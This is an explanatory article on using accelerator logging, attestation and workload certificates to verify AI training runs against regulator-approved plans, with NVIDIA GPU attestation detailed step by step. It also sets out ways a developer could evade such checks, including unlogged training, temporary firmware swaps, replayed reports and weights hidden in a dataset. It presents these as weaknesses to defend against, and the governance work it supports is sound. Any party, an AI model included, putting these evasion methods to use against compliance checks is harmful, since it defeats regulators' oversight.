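# On-Chip Logging and Workload Attestation on AI Accelerators

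## What it means for a chip to record and sign its work

On-chip logging and workload attestation are two ways to use the hardware that trained an AI model as a source of evidence about how a company trained it. In on-chip logging, a chip keeps a record of its activity. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it. Both techniques come from computer security, and AI governance researchers have proposed that regulators use them to check a company's account of its own work.

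Suppose an AI developer gives a regulator a plan for a training run, describing the data, the training method, and the amount of computation. The regulator, or a reviewer it appoints, approves the plan. Some months later the developer announces that the model is finished and that the run followed the approved plan. The reviewer then has to check whether it did. This conformity check is weak because the developer's own software wrote all the records, on machines the developer controls. Visiting the data center would reveal little because, as Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and the two differ at most in the code and the data.

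*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared three jurisdictions and found that all three depended on computation figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above a threshold. Britain relied on voluntary testing.

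### How a training run uses its machines

The models are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers called weights. In each training step, the machines process a batch of data, calculate how to change each weight to improve the result, and update the weights. Shavit describes large training runs as thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months.

Accelerators, such as data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs, are chips built to do the arithmetic. An ordinary processor, called the host, sends each accelerator instructions and data. Fast network links join hundreds or thousands of accelerators and their hosts into a cluster that carries out a single run.

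A large model has too many weights to fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers split them into shards of millions or billions of values and place one on each chip. The chips exchange results throughout the run to keep every shard up to date. A record from one accelerator therefore covers only its own part of the run. That record also consists of arithmetic, and the multiplications look much the same whether the numbers came from an approved set of documents or a forbidden one. Shavit adds that the same chips run climate models and other scientific programs, and that a chip has no straightforward way to distinguish such a program from neural network training.

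### Firmware, hashes, signatures and keys

Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip and starts before any user program. Under the definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, firmware also cannot be rewritten while it is running. Firmware is useful for record-keeping because it sits underneath the developer's training program. In Shavit's proposal, it can briefly halt the chip and read its memory without relying on that program.

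A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or of the contents of memory. A common type is 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function, finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. A developer can therefore give a reviewer the hash of a secret dataset before training and reveal the dataset only if a dispute arises. The reviewer then hashes the dataset and compares the result with the original hash. A match shows that the dataset is the one the developer hashed before training, but not that anyone trained a model on it.

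A digital signature uses a pair of keys: a private key *k*, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key *p*, which anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, a chip computes the hash *H(m)* and combines it with *k* to produce a signature *s*. Anyone who has *m*, *s* and *p* can then run a test that succeeds only if the holder of *k* signed exactly this message, so changing even one digit of *m* makes the test fail. The test does not show that *m* is true, because a chip can also sign false messages.

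The part of the chip that holds the private key is its root of trust, and all the chip's signed statements depend on it. NIST's *roots of trust* entry describes such components as "inherently trusted" and concludes that they must be secure by design. No deeper component can check them. The manufacturer vouches for the chip's key by signing the public half with a key of its own, so a reviewer can follow a chain of signatures from the chip's statement back to the manufacturer. Anyone who extracts the private key can sign statements in that chip's name on any machine, and the chain of signatures will still be valid.

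Secure boot is a start-up procedure that lets a chip run only firmware signed by an approved party. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that this party is usually the hardware vendor, and they think it may be feasible to transfer the authority to whoever does the checking. Secure boot could make logging mandatory, because the chip will not start without logging firmware if the approving party signs nothing else. Shavit notes that if the vendor has already signed versions that keep no log, the chip also needs protection against being rolled back to one of them.

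A chip can also report which software it started, whether or not it restricts what can start. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's guide to the vocabulary of attestation, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes an example device with three layers of software. Permanent code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system, before running it. The bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system. Each hash is called a measurement, and the bootloader must have no way to change its own. The measurements can then be compared with reference values, the hashes that approved software should produce.

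A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that data stays encrypted in the machine's main memory, and that the processor decrypts it with a key belonging to the running workload, computes on it in isolation, and encrypts it again on the way out. The industry calls this "confidential computing". According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the chipmaker introduced it on its accelerators with the Hopper generation. A reviewer could use confidential computing to test a developer's secret model without either side seeing the other's material. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried something similar in a pilot with the AI company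 Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

### Logs, attestations and workload certificates

People often use these three terms loosely, as if any signed output from a chip were the same kind of evidence.

A log is a record of what happened over time. It might list the training steps a chip carried out, the hours it was busy, or hashes of its memory at various moments. Its value depends on the software that wrote it and on whether anyone could edit it later.

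An attestation identifies what software was loaded, and on what hardware. According to ANSSI, it usually contains a hash of the code, the processor model, the firmware version, an identifier unique to the chip, and a signature. The reviewer verifies that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, then compares the contents with the reference values. Papers differ in how much they claim a successful check establishes. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) calls attestation a proof that a program "is running as expected" on a machine that the checker cannot inspect. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes the more careful claim that the checker has evidence that the system *was launched* with approved software in a genuine protected environment.

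ANSSI notes that a program can load more code into a protected environment after start-up, and that the attestation does not reflect the added code. The usual remedy is to ensure that the code measured at start-up loads only code it has checked. ANSSI also warns that a genuine report, taken alone, shows only that some protected environment produced it. An operator could save a report from a compliant machine and later present it as coming from another. A reviewer can guard against old reports by sending a new random number that the chip must include in what it signs, but still needs the hash of the code to know what was loaded.

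A workload certificate is a hardware-signed record that links a result to the code and data that produced it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a certificate confirming that a particular trained model came from specific code and data. This is much closer to what a conformity check needs than an attestation or a log alone. An attestation might show that an approved training program was loaded on a chip on Monday, and a log might show that the chip was busy until Friday, but neither links the model under review to that program or that week. Trusted software can create this link by hashing the inputs and outputs and signing the hashes together. Baker and colleagues mention that a limited version already exists as open-source software.

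A signature alone does not ensure that a log is true. Suppose the approved plan allows 1,000 training steps on dataset A, a collection of text from which the developer has removed all code for attacking computers. The developer's training program writes one line per step ("step 1, dataset A", and so on), and an accelerator signs the finished file. But the program actually read dataset B, which still contains the attack code. The signature is valid and nobody has changed the file since it was signed, yet every line is false because the program copied the dataset's name from a label the developer typed in.

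Now suppose the reviewer requires logging software that hashes each batch of data as the chip receives it, and uses attestation to confirm that this software was loaded. The label trick no longer works, but the developer can still hide training. The developer trains a model for 1,000 steps on dataset A, then trains the same model for another 500 steps on dataset B and deletes the log of that second session. The reviewer receives 1,000 accurate and properly signed lines. The other 500 steps are unlogged work, meaning computation that the chips did but that no submitted record accounts for.

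Baker and colleagues make this distinction when they write that certificates should be comprehensive as well as authentic. They take their framework partly from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether a country's declaration of its nuclear material is correct and whether it is complete. Completeness is harder to verify because it concerns records that the reviewer does not have. It helps to number the certificates using a running count kept in storage that the developer cannot rewrite. A reviewer who holds certificates 41 and 43 can then tell that 42 is missing. But the count only rises while the certificate-making software is running, so the method also requires some assurance that the chip never ran without that software.

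*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of methods for governing AI, distinguishes monitoring, which shows a regulator what happened, from verification, which shows that the monitoring report is true. This is a fair description of their purposes, but in the example, verifying the logging software made the record of the first 1,000 steps believable without revealing the other 500.

### When the suspect owns the machine

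Technical papers call the developer the "prover" and the reviewer the "verifier". (Birkholz and colleagues use "verifier" for whatever appraises the evidence and "relying party" for whoever acts on the result. A reviewer may be both.) In the domestic setting, the reviewer acts under the law of the developer's own country. Shavit models the developer as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain by breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The description suits a company with much to lose, since regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties. Regulators also already require firms to keep records of financial transactions, and a refusal to cooperate would itself count as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A check can deter such a developer by making discovery likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk, even if cheating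 remains possible. Tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves a visible trace, may therefore be enough where tamper-proof hardware, on which interference fails, is not achievable.

In 2023, Shavit described using on-chip logs to check compliance with training rules. Chipmakers had originally built attestation for cloud tenants who distrust the cloud operator.

That customer might be a hospital that wants to process patient records on rented machines. The hospital chooses the program but the cloud company owns the hardware, so the hospital wants proof that its program is running unaltered and that the cloud company's staff cannot look inside it. NVIDIA designed its software for this market to treat the host operating system, the cloud provider and the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several tenants) as untrusted.

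Commercial products assume that an attacker lacks physical access to the chips, but in a conformity check the developer usually has it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the things that confidential computing does not protect against. ANSSI confirms that hardware vendors generally exclude physical attacks from their security targets, and advises customers who fear a targeted attack by their provider to find one they trust or use their own hardware. That advice is sensible for a hospital but doesn't help a reviewer, because the developer using its own hardware is the party under suspicion. Shavit concedes that a developer would have unlimited physical access to its chips and could use it to undermine the mechanisms for attestation and signed firmware.

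A reviewer also can't assume that the program's author is honest. A cloud tenant trusts its own code, so it needs only a matching hash, which confirms that this code is what is running. For a reviewer, the same hash confirms that the developer's program ran unaltered, which is of little use if the program itself departs from the approved plan. NVIDIA's list of exclusions covers this case too, as malicious software supplied by the model's owner. The encryption that keeps a hospital's data from a curious cloud operator also keeps the developer's data from the reviewer. NVIDIA accepts that an operator can always shut a machine down, which for a tenant means an outage. For a reviewer, it may mean a gap in the records, and the gap alone doesn't show whether the chip was off or was working without its logging firmware.

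Some of the trust behind commercial attestation carries over to domestic regulation. A domestic reviewer can often assume that the chipmaker is not helping the developer cheat, and can then rely on the chipmaker's keys and approved firmware. Baker and colleagues write mainly about agreements between rival states, where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users might all conspire against the inspector. Several of the security experts they interviewed found this far from the threats they normally consider. Where the developer rents its chips, the cloud company may serve as a witness, an option that *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises for domestic regulation. A developer that owns its data center has no cloud company to act as a witness. Ansari sees a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation the cloud industry sells and attestation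 that could withstand a state with physical control of the chips. A developer with its own data center also has that control, though a company that fears prosecution is a weaker opponent than a state.

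## Turning an approved training plan into statements hardware can sign

A training plan describes a run in terms such as "dataset" and "training step", but hardware signs hashes, version numbers and counts. Before approving a plan, a reviewer must work out which signed statement, if any, could later confirm each line.

### An example plan

The following invented plan serves as a running example. A developer proposes to train a language model with 200 billion parameters, or weights, on 8,192 accelerators for 50 days. The run has 720,000 training steps of 6 seconds each. The cluster processes 16.4 million tokens (words or word fragments) per step, for a total of 11.8 trillion. The model is dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token. The plan also specifies the code, the dataset, the firmware and the settings, such as how far each step may move the weights, and the developer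 promises a hash of the final weights.

One way for the reviewer to work out the amount of computation is to start from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how the weights should change.

6 × (2 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.18 × 10¹³ tokens) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The other starts from the hardware. Shavit puts the peak speed of an NVIDIA H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so the plan assumes they average 40% of that peak. Fifty days is 4.32 million seconds.

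8,192 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.40 × (4.32 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The example run is above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The two results agree here because of the 40% utilization figure, and a reviewer who can confirm the number of chips and days still depends on the developer for that figure. If the chips actually averaged 50%, the same cluster could have run another 180,000 steps in the same 50 days.

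The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, or 216,000 steps in the example. That may be good enough for deciding which duties apply to a model, but far too loose for checking whether a developer kept to a plan. The Commission also lets developers leave some of the chips' work out of the total. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later, and developers need not count the repeated calculations. An accurate on-chip count could therefore be higher than the figure in the plan, so the plan has to specify which operations its figure includes.

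### The plan line by line

In the table, "software signing" means that an ordinary program holds the signing key, with no protection from the accelerator.

| Line of the plan | What reaches the accelerator | Statement that hardware could sign | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | A long series of small compiled programs from the host | "This machine was running the training program with hash X" | Shown in research, measured on the host |
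| Data | Batches of numbers that stand for tokens | "The batch for step 5,001 had hash X" | Shown in research with software signing; proposed for hardware |
| Settings | A few numbers passed to the small programs or built into them | "The run used the settings file with hash X" | Shown in research with software signing |
| 720,000 steps | A repeating cycle of small programs | "The training program updated the weights 720,000 times" | Shown in research with software signing |
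| 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations | The arithmetic itself, which built-in counters can tally | "This chip contributed 1.7 × 10²¹ operations to the run" | Counters on sale, but unsigned; signed totals proposed |
| Cluster of 8,192 accelerators | Traffic on the chip's own links | "These accelerators and switches belonged to one cluster" | On sale for GPUs that share switches; proposed for the whole cluster |
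| Firmware | The firmware, at start-up | "This chip started firmware version V, with secure boot on" | On sale |
| Final weights | One shard of the model | "After the last step, this shard had hash X" | Shown in research with software signing; proposed for hardware |

Products on sale cover the firmware line best. NVIDIA says its GPU attestation measures the hardware configuration, the firmware, the chip's state at start-up and during operation, and the low-level code that the driver loads. The measurements during operation cover the GPU's configuration, not the user's program. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the list of results that a checker receives, has 31 detailed entries. Many only show whether a certificate or signature was valid. Others give the chip's identity, its firmware and driver versions, and whether secure boot and the debugging functions are on. No entry refers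 to a training step, a batch of data or a set of weights.

One optional entry lists a GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link neighbouring GPUs. Google Cloud offers customers a report that covers GPUs and their NVSwitches, and NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends attestation to several NVIDIA network cards. Each of these reports identifies only part of a cluster, so if the example developer puts eight accelerators in each server, the reviewer would have to combine reports from 1,024 servers.

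*EnclaveX* (2026) describes a working method for attesting the training code through the host. The host first attests its own operating system and its GPUs. A module inside that operating system then hashes the running training program and signs the hash. A separate service releases the keys to the data only if the hash satisfies an agreed policy.

Researchers have mostly handled data, settings, steps and final weights in software. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that hashes and signs a run's inputs, parameters and outputs. The platform accepts only a fixed training procedure, because a user who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record. A company training a 200-billion-parameter model would probably insist on its own code. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) does not need a fixed procedure and produces a signed record of every training step. The largest model tested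 had about 2 billion parameters, a hundredth of that size, and the signer was a deliberately scrambled program. Liu and Sharma state as an engineering assumption that the developer cannot forge or modify this program, which is a lot to assume when the developer controls the whole machine.

Accelerators measure their own work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy using nine readings available on NVIDIA GPUs, including power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host, taken once a second. These readings contain no code, weights or data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) says their main weakness as evidence is that the operator controls the software that reads them. Ansari reports that the H100 also has counters for arithmetic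 operations, designed for debugging, and judges that tamper-resistant metering on the chip still needs research and development.

### From machine events to training concepts

The research systems have an advantage over firmware on the chip because they work at a level where the data is still labeled as data. A programmer's training code has names for the weights, the batch and the step. The host then translates that code into small compiled programs called kernels. A typical kernel multiplies the numbers starting at one memory address by the numbers starting at another and writes the results to a third. The names are gone by then, and nothing in the arithmetic shows which numbers are weights and which are text.

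A training step is just as hard to identify. It ends when all the weights have their new values, so firmware that counts steps must first locate the weights, and each chip holds only a shard of them. In the example, the 200 billion weights take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each, five times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. The average chip's share of a step is 2,000 tokens.

Shavit points out that different training programs keep the weights in different regions of memory, and suggests two ways to locate the weights. The firmware could log the regions that the developer says contain them, along with a copy of the compiled code. An analyst would later match that code to the developer's source code and study how it assigns memory. Alternatively, a server the reviewer trusts could inspect the compiled code in advance and sign it, and the chip would run only signed code. Shavit calls this option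 more invasive. It would also make the developer's daily work depend on the reviewer's server, since engineers change training code often.

Even with the right regions identified, someone has to combine the chips' separate records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a second processor, sealed with the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure, that issues signed "receipts". A receipt might record how many operations a chip contributed to an intermediate result. The processors would pass receipts along with the results and combine them, until the entries from 8,192 chips became one statement such as "this model took less than 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations". The reviewer would never see the details. This works for quantities because they can be added mechanically. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail for claims that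 nobody can state precisely, and give the "safety" of a model as a likely case.

### Declaring where the weights and data are

Baker and colleagues propose that the developer supply the missing names in a fixed-format declaration, attached when it loads a job onto the cluster. The declaration states whether the job is training or inference (using a finished model), and which memory locations or data packets will hold the weights, the training data and any user data. The code needs no separate declaration because the developer has to load it onto the host anyway. System software, which secure boot keeps in place, then checks the declaration against the code, what happens in memory during the run, or both.

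The check relies on weights and data behaving differently. During training, weights take part in the exchanges through which chips combine their results, and at the end they are the main thing that leaves the cluster. A block of memory that the developer declared as weights would be suspicious if it never changed. The system software could run such tests, or the reviewer could run them in a trusted execution environment to keep the exact criteria from the developer. A third option is to sign a log of the activity, in effect a workload certificate, and test it later.

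A false declaration could still pass. Baker and colleagues warn that the real weights or data might be encoded in innocent-looking inputs or outputs. They describe "training" code that discards the result of its calculations and overwrites the weights with finished values hidden in the data.

In the example plan, this trick would take up little of the dataset. Suppose the developer's software uses a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. Each token is then a 16-bit number, which is enough to store one weight in a common format. A complete model of 200 billion weights would fit into 200 billion tokens, or 1.7% of the dataset, and the cluster would read them in about 20 hours. The developer could train a forbidden model elsewhere, hide it in the dataset before the reviewer approves the plan, and have the approved run unpack it. Every batch would match its approved hash and the step count would be correct,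 because the hidden model and the code to unpack it were already part of the plan when the reviewer approved it.

A reviewer therefore has to examine the data and code themselves as well as their hashes. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether tokens occur about as often as they do in ordinary text, since the tokens in encoded weights probably would not. The developer could also show where a random sample of the data came from, or an existing AI model could read through it. For code, the reviewer could require the standard structure of training, with separate functions for making a prediction, measuring the error and updating the weights, so that an instruction to copy data over the weights would stand out. Each test has gaps. A patient developer could disguise the encoded weights as plausible text, though this would take more tokens, and honest data might fail if it is unusual, such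 as text in a rare language.

In some kinds of training, a model inside the cluster generates text and then learns from it, so software that hashes only data arriving from outside would miss part of the training data. Petrie and colleagues raise the related problem that a developer could bring in uncounted computation through supposed training data, though they expect it to be solvable. Baker and colleagues still list checking code, and model and data locations, against deliberate disguise as an open research problem. For now, a declaration is most useful for holding the developer to a specific statement, because a covert adversary has more to fear from signing something false than from leaving an ambiguous log.

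### What a reviewer could learn, and what stays off the chip

If these problems were solved, a reviewer could learn the properties Shavit lists: the total computation, features of the training data and settings, and the finished model's scores on tests of its abilities. A reviewer might ask whether the training text included code for breaking into computers, or what fraction of the steps used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful outputs. Rules could combine these properties, for instance by capping a model's score on a hacking test if reinforcement learning on programming tasks used more than a set amount of computation. The reviewer can't read any of this directly from a signed hash, and needs either the data, settings and weights behind the hashes or a trusted program to examine them.

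Other lines of a plan leave no trace in the computation. Suppose the example developer says the model is for medical research, and promises that a safety committee will examine it after step 360,000 before training continues. Hardware could record that the run paused at that step, and even prevent it from resuming without a signature from the committee's key. But the signature would be the same whether the members studied the test results or approved them unread, and the arithmetic would be the same if the developer meant to sell the model for something else. A chip also can't determine whether the company had permission to use its data, or whether managers overruled an engineer who wanted to stop. A reviewer needs documents and people to answer these questions, and Baker and colleagues include staff interviews and whistleblower programmes in their scheme alongside the hardware.

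## Checking each chip's identity and firmware

To check the firmware line of the example plan, the reviewer needs to know whether each of the 8,192 accelerators is genuine and which firmware it is running. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can produce signed evidence of both.

NVIDIA publishes overviews of the procedure but leaves out many details. Much of the rest comes from *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026). The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, intercepted messages between NVIDIA's software and a Hopper H100 chip and compared its findings with NVIDIA's patents.

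### From the factory to start-up

When NVIDIA makes an H100, it burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip, and nobody can change it afterwards. Gu and colleagues conclude that only one small security processor on the GPU can read the key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Blackwell chips also have a fused key, which is never exposed to the host, the firmware or other software. This identity key is the chip's root of trust, and NVIDIA vouches for it with a certificate.

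At power-on, secure boot starts several small processors on the GPU in order. The first starts by running permanent code that checks the signature on its firmware, and some servers have an extra security chip that also checks it. NVIDIA's driver on the host then sends the firmware for the processor that manages the GPU. The first processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the opening part of that firmware, and that part checks the rest before running it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that hardware then prevents any change to the firmware until the next reset.

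This firmware usually comes with the driver, so a developer picks a firmware version whenever it installs a driver. Secure boot limits the choice to versions that NVIDIA has signed, but the reviewer still needs to know which one is running. When the chip starts, it therefore hashes certain firmware and mixes the hash with the fused secret to make a second key, the attestation key.

attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware hash)

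Changing that firmware changes the attestation key, so a modified version cannot sign reports with the approved version's key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. One result on NVIDIA's list shows whether the firmware identifier in this certificate matches the one in the report.

### Requesting and checking a report

1. The reviewer generates a random number of 32 bytes, called a nonce, and sends it to the machine. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation tool includes an option for supplying one. The reviewer has to choose the number, because a developer who chose it could have prepared the report days earlier.
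2. The chip returns a report signed with the attestation key. It contains the nonce, 64 records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
3. The reviewer's software assembles a chain of five certificates, which leads from the attestation key through the chip's identity key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The chip supplies two of the five and the driver supplies three. The software replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, since a compromised driver could supply a false one.
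4. The software asks NVIDIA's revocation service whether each certificate is still good. NVIDIA can revoke a certificate if, for example, it learns that someone has extracted a key.
5. The software downloads two files of reference values, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS (the firmware stored on the GPU board). It checks NVIDIA's signature on each and compares the 64 records with the permitted values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

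A careless reviewer can weaken the revocation check by copying the example query in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, which turns off signature checking and omits the nonce that shows the response is new. A developer who controls the network could then answer the query with an old "good" response, though these settings may be harmless for a quick test on a trusted network.

A match also covers only the settings NVIDIA chooses to measure, because hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical. The report has no entries about training, so an H100 that has trained a model for 50 days and one that has sat idle since start-up can produce reports that differ only in the nonce and the chip's identity.

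### What the host processor adds

A GPU runs whatever programs its host sends. To use confidential computing on Hopper or Blackwell, the host needs a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, preferably the stronger SEV-SNP version. These features create a confidential virtual machine, a computer defined in software that runs on the physical one as a trusted execution environment. The processor signs a report on the virtual machine, much as the GPU signs one on itself.

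A reviewer can check the two reports together. Intel's attestation service checks the TDX report, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and returns both results in one signed statement. The GPU report covers the chip and its firmware, and the processor's report covers the software that controls the chip. If someone breaks into the virtual machine, the GPU's protections help little, because the virtual machine has full control over the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues list many flaws that researchers have found in TDX and SEV-SNP, many of which required firmware updates, so the reviewer must also check the host processor's firmware version.

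NVIDIA's attestation software also works on GPUs outside confidential mode. A developer could use it to confirm the plan's firmware line without moving its training into a confidential virtual machine, but the reviewer would then have no signed evidence about the host's software.

Even in confidential mode, NVIDIA's default arrangements rely on the customer being honest. In one setup NVIDIA describes, for AI labs that run their own hosts, the lab's host software and administrators "remain trusted". In a conformity check, those administrators work for the party being checked. The customer also controls whether the GPU accepts work. After a successful attestation, the user has to mark the GPU as ready, and an administrator could presumably give the same command after a failed one.

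The reviewer can create a stronger barrier by withholding a decryption key that the run needs. NVIDIA supports Trustee, a separate program that checks evidence from the processor and the GPU and releases a key only if both pass. If the reviewer ran Trustee and the training program or its data were encrypted, the approved run could not start on a machine that failed the check. A developer with an unencrypted copy could still use it to train elsewhere.

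### Other accelerators and open designs

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists three generations with confidential computing: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. NVIDIA began authenticating GPU firmware earlier, with the Volta generation, and added firmware revocation during the next two, Turing and Ampere. The on-chip root of trust and measured start-up came only with Hopper, so a cluster of A100s, which are Ampere chips, lacks features the procedure above depends on.

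Support for attestation varies among other companies' accelerators. AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines on its server processors but does not attest its Instinct accelerators, which need their own root of trust and signed reports. Google uses attestation with its TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service it announced in 2025 for processing phone users' data in its own data centers. In 2024, Huawei researchers published Ascend-CC, a research design that attests both an Ascend accelerator and the task given to it, which brings it closer to a workload certificate.

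Google and Huawei also train AI models. If Google trains one on its own TPUs, the company under review also made the chips, controls their keys and decides which firmware counts as approved. With NVIDIA's chips, the reviewer is at least relying on a third party, unless the model is one of NVIDIA's own, such as Nemotron.

Publishing the design of the root of trust would let outsiders inspect the component they depend on most. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched one such design, Caliptra, in 2022. Chipmakers can build it into a larger chip, where it measures the first firmware to start, protects the identity key and signs reports. OpenTitan, led by Google and the British non-profit lowRISC, is a complete security chip that can sit beside another processor. Production began in 2025.

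Neither Caliptra nor OpenTitan makes an accelerator ready for conformity checks. As Ansari notes, Petrie and colleagues recommend using one of them for the sealed processor that would issue their signed receipts, but that processor is still a proposal. Baker and colleagues likewise say that thoroughly vetted open security designs still need to be developed and built into leading AI chips. An open root of trust would make a chip's reports of its identity and firmware more credible, but someone would still have to write the firmware that logs training.

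### The time between reports

An attestation report describes the chip's state only at the moment the chip responds to the reviewer's request. That is usually enough for commercial customers, and NVIDIA calls attestation "typically a one-time startup event". But the chip's state could change after startup during a 50-day training run.

Suppose a chipmaker releases firmware that logs training, and the approved plan requires it. All 8,192 chips pass on day 1. On day 20 the developer restarts them with an ordinary version that keeps no log, trains on forbidden data for a day, then restarts them with the logging version. Every chip passes on day 50. NVIDIA's list of results doesn't include the number of restarts or the time since the last one. A developer can already switch confidential mode off and on in a similar way, by changing a stored setting and resetting the GPU.

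Confidential mode provides some evidence of whether a GPU has been reset. At start-up, the GPU and the driver in the virtual machine agree on temporary keys, which a reset destroys. If approved software in the virtual machine could still use the day-1 keys on day 50, the GPU would not have been reset in between. No vendor sells this as a check, and in a cluster of this size, faults would force many legitimate restarts.

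Baker and colleagues propose more general remedies. The most direct is to use secure boot to make the logging firmware mandatory. A single report would then cover a much longer period, but the chipmaker would have to prevent these particular chips from starting any of its other signed firmware, including versions engineers use to find faults.

A counter would be less restrictive. The chip would record how long it had run without the logging firmware and include the total in its next signed report. In the example, each chip's counter might read 0 hours on day 1 and 24 hours on day 50, and the developer would have to explain the missing day, perhaps with a good reason such as maintenance. The counter would have to run whenever the chip had power, whichever firmware was in use, and no firmware must be able to set it back. A count of restarts would be simpler to build but would show only that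 an interruption took place, not how long it lasted.

Random requests need less new hardware. The reviewer asks for reports at unpredictable times and allows too little time to restart a chip before answering. If the chips spend a fraction *f* of the run without the required firmware, the chance that at least one of *n* requests finds a chip in that state is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

A day without logging is 2% of a 50-day run. Three random requests a day, 150 in total, would have about a 95% chance of catching it. Each request could go to any chip because the whole cluster changed firmware together. If the developer switched only a tenth of the chips for that day, the reviewer would need about 1,500 requests for the same chance, which is still less than one per chip over the run. Both estimates assume that the developer can't predict the requests and that every late answer counts as a failure.

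Power sensors offer a check that does not depend on the chip's firmware. A meter on a server's power supply would show if its GPUs were busy during hours the reviewer had no log for. The reviewer could not tell from the reading what the GPUs were running, and would have to protect the meter from tampering by the developer.

Of these remedies, random requests are the closest to being usable by a reviewer now. NVIDIA's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, checks the integrity of a customer's GPUs daily or on demand. It supports attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, so it could not check the H100s in the example. According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes, customers can also request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA, which a developer could pass to a reviewer without being able to edit it.

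But the service collects its evidence through a program on the developer's host. The program regularly sends a signal that it is running, but a failed network cable would also stop the signal. The developer chooses which machines to enroll and can delete one from the inventory. A signed inventory is therefore good evidence about the machines it lists, but it does little to show that no others exist.

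NVIDIA is also working on attestation that does not go through the host's main software, according to a June conference talk by Nertney and Gilson (2026). This would help with random requests if the reviewer controlled the separate channel. Nertney and Gilson also list relay and substitution, in which one component answers in place of another, among the industry's unsolved problems.

### Preventing a return to older firmware

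Mandatory logging firmware is of little use if the chip will still start an older version, whose signature is also valid. The usual defense is to store a minimum version number in fuses or other storage where it can only increase, and to have the chip reject any firmware with a lower number. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the threats that confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips should withstand.

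A reviewer can also reject old firmware that the chip itself allows to run, because the chip's report includes the version number. The minimum acceptable version rises over time. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 with VBIOS version 96.00.61.00.01. In later release notes, NVIDIA requires at least 96.00.D9 to run a single H100 in confidential mode (the digits are hexadecimal, so D9 is higher than 61). The H100 they tested was genuine and in a valid state at the time, but it would now need an update.

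For a regulator, refusing the report is probably more practical than blocking the firmware. If NVIDIA revoked every firmware version without logging, it would force the change on customers worldwide who are under no such rule. A reviewer can instead require that reports from the chips in one cluster show a version with logging. But this check applies only when a chip produces a report, so the reviewer still needs a counter or random requests to cover the time between reports.

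### What the reviewer does with each result

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives advice on failed checks to customers who want a working GPU. A reviewer also needs to know what a failed check means for training that has already happened.

| Result | NVIDIA's advice to customers | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Mark the GPU as ready | Accept the chip's identity and firmware for that moment, and store the signed report |
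| Outdated firmware | Install a supported version | Set a deadline for the update; reject earlier work only if the old version lacked required logging or had a serious flaw |
| Revoked firmware | Change to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked | Stop accepting new reports from that version, and find out why NVIDIA revoked it |
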